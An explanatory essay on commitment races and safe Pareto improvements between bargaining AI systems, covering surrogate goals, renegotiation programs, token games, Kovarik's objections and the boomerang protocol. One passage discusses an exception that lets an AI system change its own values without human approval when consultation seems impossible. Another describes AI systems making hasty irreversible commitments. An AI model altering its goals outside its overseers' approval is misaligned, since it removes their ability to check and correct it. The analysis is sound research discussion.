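A threatener can also turn a threat into a warning. Suppose the ransomware gang copies the files before encrypting them, and can sell the copies for $30,000 if the company won't pay. It now gains $10,000 from attacking a company that refuses. By Parfit's test, its demand has become a warning, and refusal no longer deters the attack. Samin answers that people should still refuse if somebody arranged the incentives to extract a payment. To follow this advice, the company needs to know why the gang set up a way to sell the files.

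### Does a good solution exist?

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo discussed the question in the comments on *The Commitment Races problem*. Yudkowsky wrote that commitment races happen only between agents who "in some sense, act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. If someone demanded $6 out of $10, he would accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, and committing earlier would not help the person making the demand. He expected the correct version of this reasoning to work in every case.

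Kokotajlo agreed that a rational agent would probably handle such cases well, but doubted that the AI systems people build will be rational in this sense. Standard theories of choice recommend making the best reply to whatever the other side has done. A system might learn this approach from its designers or its surroundings, and bind itself before it learns anything better.

Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer from one game to a general decision theory. Dai thought everyone might simply end up trying to win the race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky then accepted that there is a basic problem nobody in the discussion knew how to solve, and said the example was meant to show what a solution would have to look like.

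Kokotajlo replied that perhaps no simple rule would do well among many different agents who learn about each other and make commitments. He suggested that an agent might instead learn to recognise exploitation from experience and history, and avoid thinking in detail about its opponents until it had worked out how to bargain. He expected advanced AI systems to manage at least as well as human societies, but still considered the risk too high to ignore.

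### When refusal works

In the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, responders who could bind themselves to a minimum offer used this to their advantage, though less than theory predicts. The experiment made this easy because, when only the responder could commit, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer and knew it would hold. An equal split was also an obvious standard of fairness for both players.

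Outside the laboratory, a proposer may commit to a demand before hearing about the minimum, or may think the minimum is a bluff. A proposer with a different baseline may see the minimum itself as a threat and refuse to give in to it. An agent that plans to refuse greedy demands should therefore announce its policy before others commit themselves, in a form they can check.

This gives the refuser a reason to hurry too, as Kokotajlo observed in the same discussion. If both sides rush to bind themselves to accepting nothing less than half, their demands are compatible and no harm follows. If each sincerely believes it deserves 60 percent and flatly refuses to take less, they both get nothing. Under the softer policy, each would accept the other's demand only about two thirds of the time (0.4 / 0.6), so they would still lose a third of the pie on average.

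## Can agents make clashing commitments less costly?

People refuse greedy demands in the hope of discouraging them, but when this fails, both sides suffer the full harm of the clash. Another approach is to leave the demands as they are and make the clash less harmful. For example, two countries that claim the same territory could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

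A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents can accept it without agreeing on what is fair or on who would have won without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on SPIs in April 2026.

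### Demands without armies

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament lets a commission whose judgement it trusts decide whether to demand the desert or refrain. Either way, the commission raises an army, because an armed neighbour could invade a country without one. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

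Before the commissions decide, each parliament changes its commission's instructions to forbid raising an army and to require treating clashing demands as if they still led to war. A parliament could enforce this by paying its commission according to the middle column of the table, which lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Original game, with armies | New game, as the commissions score it | New game, as the countries experience it |
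|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now does the countries far less harm than a war would.

In symbols, let G be the original game and G′ the new one. Let play(G) be whatever outcome the commissions reach in G, and let uᵢ be the payoff to country i by its own interests. Then G′ is an SPI on G if

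```
uᵢ(play(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(play(G))   for every country i, with certainty
```

"With certainty" means nobody has to estimate how likely war was. The result depends on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

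The size of the benefit depends on how the commissions play. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have clashed, the instructions leave the payoffs unchanged.

The commissions must score an unarmed clash as if it were war. If they scored it at its true value of 1 for each country, demanding would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so both would demand and get 1. A parliament that expected to win the desert, worth 2, would reject that arrangement. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, or it could face its neighbour's army without one of its own.

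### A harmless target for threats

A surrogate goal is a goal an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

Suppose Ann is an AI system that looks after an archive, and losing it would cost her 100. Ben threatens to destroy it unless she pays him 10. She gives in 80 percent of the time. When she refuses, he carries out the threat, which costs him 2. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

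1. Before anyone threatens her, Ann changes her goals so that she also hates the existence of a certain metal sphere. By her original goals, the sphere is harmless.
2. She lets others verify the change.
3. Ben can now threaten to make the sphere, which would cost him only 1. Ann gives in to this threat just as often, so he prefers it.
4. When she refuses, he makes the sphere, and the archive survives.

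Judged by her original goals, Ann's average loss falls from 28 to 8. Ben's average gain rises from 7.6 to 7.8, so he has a reason to accept the change.

Ann must give in to threats to make a sphere exactly as often as she would to equally credible threats against the archive. If she gave in only 70 percent of the time, Ben would average 6.7 from threatening to make a sphere and would go back to threatening the archive. If she gave in 90 percent of the time, he would average 8.9, which would invite more threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition concession equivalence and notes that Ann could meet it by adopting a policy for such threats, without changing her goals more broadly. But her original goals give her no reason to concede anything to prevent a sphere, so something else would have to hold her to the policy.

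This method does nothing about the payments themselves. Baumann notes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that Alice, the character in his example, might still give away resources when threatened. The method also fails if the substitute is badly chosen. If Ben had to spend 3 to make the sphere, he would average 7.4 from threatening it, so he would prefer to threaten the archive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this as a key obstacle, because only the threatener may know what each threat would cost to carry out.

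The method also works only against people who cause harm purely for leverage. A ransomware gang that can sell a company's files would still want to steal the real ones rather than a worthless substitute.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's. In the paper's example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their owners, here called Ann and Ben, to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may still insist on its owner's favourite slot if it thinks the other will probably yield.

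A renegotiation program adds a further step to whatever program a player was going to use:

```
function renegotiate(other):
    if other is not a renegotiation program:
        return default(other)
    outcome = what the two default programs would do
    if both programs propose the same improvement on outcome:
        return my part of the improvement
    otherwise:
        return my part of outcome
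```

If both programs propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, Ann and Ben each get 1 instead of 0.

A program that lowered its demand after a clash would be easy to exploit, because Ben could write a program that demanded more from any opponent that backs down. A renegotiation program differs, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, because it departs from its default only if the other side demands no more from it than it would have demanded from a program that always kept to that default. If Ben asks for more because he expects to renegotiate, the program won't renegotiate with him.

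The players still have to agree on which improvement to make, and this could bring back the original dispute. In a proposal by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, and a fixed rule chooses one from the overlap. Each set can depend on the other program. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. This minimum is the least a player could get in any efficient outcome, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. It is 1 for each player in the scheduling game and −1 in Ann and Ben's game of Chicken, where −1 is the payoff for swerving alone and −10 is the payoff for a crash.

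Ann can safely offer slot 3 because it gives Ben no more than he would get by accepting her demand for slot 1. If she instead offered to settle any clash by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each of them on average, Ben would never accept slot 1, because he could get more by clashing.

The guarantee helps little in some disputes. If Ann and Ben are dividing a pie and get nothing when their demands clash, one efficient outcome gives Ann the whole pie and another gives it all to Ben. The guaranteed minimum for each is then zero, the same as in a clash. Renegotiation helps most where conflict is worse than surrender, as in a war.

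The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The players submit their programs independently, and each program can read the other exactly.
- Each player is certain that the other's program will not treat theirs worse for being willing to renegotiate.
- Each player is certain that accepting the minimum as a fallback will not lead the other to withdraw better offers.
- Players who expect to do equally well with or without an extra opportunity to renegotiate choose to have it.

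The argument for ruling out such punishment is that a player who bargained harder against renegotiators would lose the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since found a weakness in the published method, which offers the fallback to every program of the right general type, including one that renegotiates aggressively. An aggressive player therefore has little to lose. The group thinks it can fix this by making the offer conditional, but it has not yet confirmed that the proof still works.

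### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs both require one side to inspect the other's goals or code in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies promises that others can check by watching what happens. In the simplest kind, disarmament, players promise not to use certain actions. In another, players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, and they promise to choose their actions based on that default.

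The remaining kind uses a token game, in which the players only announce moves. Before it starts, they promise what they will really do after each combination of announcements. If everyone keeps these promises, the announcements have real consequences, and the players can treat the token game like the original one. But checking afterwards whether the players kept their promises does not prevent anyone from breaking them, so they still need a court, a reputation or some other penalty.

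Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. A crash gives each driver −9, and swerving together gives each 3. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver can also concede completely, which gives the other 8 and the conceding driver 0. Nobody would choose this in the ordinary game, but the drivers can promise to use it after certain announcements and share the proceeds. In the token game, the payoffs of 5 and 1 become 5 and 3, the payoffs of 3 each become 4 each, and a crash gives each driver −2 instead of −9.

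Every payoff in this example moves halfway towards 5, which keeps the incentives the same. Such a shift is impossible in Ann and Ben's version of Chicken. Three of its four outcomes are already efficient, so the players cannot improve them, and improving only the crash would make driving straight more attractive. A token game therefore cannot help them, even if they can also promise to destroy part of their own winnings. Selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the announcements could help, because it brings in money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works in almost any game where the players' payoffs do not always add up to the same total.

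### Would cheaper conflict raise demands?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everyone at least as well off for any given set of original strategies. But it can still leave them worse off if they choose greedier strategies because they expect a clash to be less harmful.

This could happen with the two AI systems that can each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource. Suppose each estimates a 30 percent chance that the other will lock in its demand without looking.

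```
                 Clash leaves nothing      Clash leaves 30% each
Lock in 60%:     0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42          0.42 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51
Wait:            0.47                      0.47
```

If a clash would leave both systems with nothing, both wait and split the resource equally. If an arrangement would still give each system 30 percent after a clash, both lock in their demands and each gets 30 percent.

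Vojta Kovarik's main objection to surrogate goals is that they can change how the target responds to threats. In Kovarik's example, bandits rob caravans at gunpoint. A caravan announces that it will treat toy guns exactly like real ones. It will give in just as often, and anyone shot with a toy gun will lie down and play dead until the robbery is over. The bandits switch to toy guns because they are cheaper and the bandits would prefer not to kill anyone. But the caravan now risks much less by resisting, so it has a reason to resist more often. If the bandits expect this, they will go back to real guns.

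One reply was that the caravan should commit to resisting no more often than before. It would be tempted to break that commitment, much as a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem is tempted to take both boxes once the prediction has been made. On this view, the temptation is a reason to build agents that can withstand it. The caravan could also develop a reputation for keeping to its old behaviour, so that bandits use toy guns against it and real guns against others.

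Kovarik answered that bandits can't observe how often a caravan would have resisted if nobody had thought of toy guns. If many people send out caravans, those who instruct theirs to resist more will do better and drive out the rest. This seems a serious problem for companies that repeatedly deploy and adjust AI systems, since they could make each new version a little more aggressive without announcing it.

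Oesterheld accepts that the problem is real but thinks it is manageable in some settings. In one example, two people each send a lawyer to negotiate, under a contract that pays the lawyer according to the modified game. The lawyers have no reason to become more aggressive, even if their clients beg them to. The clients might hire more aggressive lawyers in the first place, but Oesterheld doubts they could easily identify them. Kovarik suspects people are better at this than they realise.

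The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two tests for whether an agent has kept its demands down:

- *Participation independence*: the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

The AI systems that commit to demanding 60 percent because they expect a less damaging clash could pass the first test and fail the second. Each makes the same demand whether or not the other takes part, but would have waited if it had known there would be no SPI. Researchers disagree about whether the second test is necessary.

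### Taking part in time

Some SPIs need no agreement. The caravan can announce its policy on toy guns by itself, and if the bandits ignore it, the caravan is no worse off. The policy does risk attracting more bandits, since robbery now has less of a downside for them, so the caravan might require them to make a toy-gun attack almost as bad for themselves as an attack with real guns.

When both sides must take part, they may prefer different terms. Kovarik argues that choosing an SPI can be as hard as settling the original dispute. Oesterheld agrees about some games, but says that in others any SPI that leaves no room for further improvement would greatly reduce the harm, so even the less favoured side gains a lot. Each side must also be able to verify how the other would have bargained without the SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that surrogate goals could avoid this requirement, because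 the other side might need to check only that the goal had changed.

An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If Ann comes to hate the sphere before she decides how hard to bargain, she has something to lose from a threat involving it. But if she settles her demands first, she can make them greedier, because she knows that changing her goals later will spare the archive. Others may therefore refuse to accept a surrogate goal from an agent that has already bound itself.

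Safety rules could also prevent an SPI by accident. The agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consultation is impossible, and describes the added risk as minimal. But the developers would have to trust the system to judge when the exception applied, which would be difficult if they already doubted its values.

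### The 2026 agenda and its critics

A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AI systems would not work this out for themselves, and what tests of current models could reveal about those systems. The agenda expects AI systems to use SPIs by default. It argues for doing research now because early systems, or the people in charge of them, might make hasty commitments that rule SPIs out, and because general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. In reply, the agenda's author added that safety researchers commonly study current models to prepare for more dangerous ones.

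Another critic thought intelligent agents could avoid the problem by using the policy Samin describes for greedy demands. DiGiovanni, who leads the group's work on SPIs, repeated the objection that the other side may have bound itself while expecting a different policy. Kovarik asked for a list of concrete situations in which SPIs should help, which seems fair because most examples so far are games and stories.

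The group plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments when a safer alternative is available, can recognise an SPI, and seek relevant information before a high-stakes decision. Its main finding about current models so far is anecdotal. In April 2026 it reported that they were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they helped with some tasks. Newer models may do better.

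DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for these tests and what should count as a clear failure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the group has posted a brief report on its first tests and is building a benchmark. It also says a staff shortage is slowing the work. This is too little evidence to estimate how often a model would rule out an SPI in a real negotiation.

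### Commitments that can come back

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for letting agents withdraw clashing commitments before they take effect. Agents register their commitments with a system that everyone trusts to record the time, such as the Ethereum network or an international body. It has three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and nobody can shorten it.
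2. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. It reveals the decision only afterwards.
3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose the period is one minute. Ann registers a commitment to drive straight. A second later, before seeing hers, Ben registers the same commitment. With ordinary commitments, they would crash. Under the protocol, both have most of a minute to notice the clash. Ben registered later, so only he can submit a conditional decision, and he chooses to withdraw if Ann does not. Ann keeps her commitment, and Ben swerves.

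Ann gets the better result because she was a second faster, so the protocol creates a race to register first. The rules are meant to prevent any later races. The waiting period is fixed because agents would race to end it early if they could. Their decisions about whether to withdraw are sealed because they might otherwise race to convince each other that they will not. Anyone who learns a decision early can also cancel the commitment, so Ann cannot safely show hers to Ben.

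Another rule lets the agents use the waiting time to find a better deal. Suppose Ann would gain 10 if Ben swerved, while he would lose 20 by damaging his car. Ben could propose that they both stop, and offer to publicly call her the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11, and he would lose only 1. He registers this offer as a new commitment and allows Ann to make her decision conditional on it, even though it becomes binding after hers. Without this permission, she would have to give up her advantage before she knew whether he would keep his word.

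The protocol doesn't force Ben to yield. He could keep his commitment unconditionally, either in the hope that fear makes Ann withdraw or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Ann could also evade the seal by announcing her decision and paying a trusted go-between to submit it for her.

The hardest problem is adoption, because agents can still bind themselves outside the protocol. Those that expect to win races to commit have the most reason to stay out, since joining would take away some of their power to commit ruthlessly. The protocol would therefore be easier to introduce before anyone knows who will be fastest. Slower agents may also hesitate, because the rules favour whoever registers first, but swerving would still be better for them than a crash.
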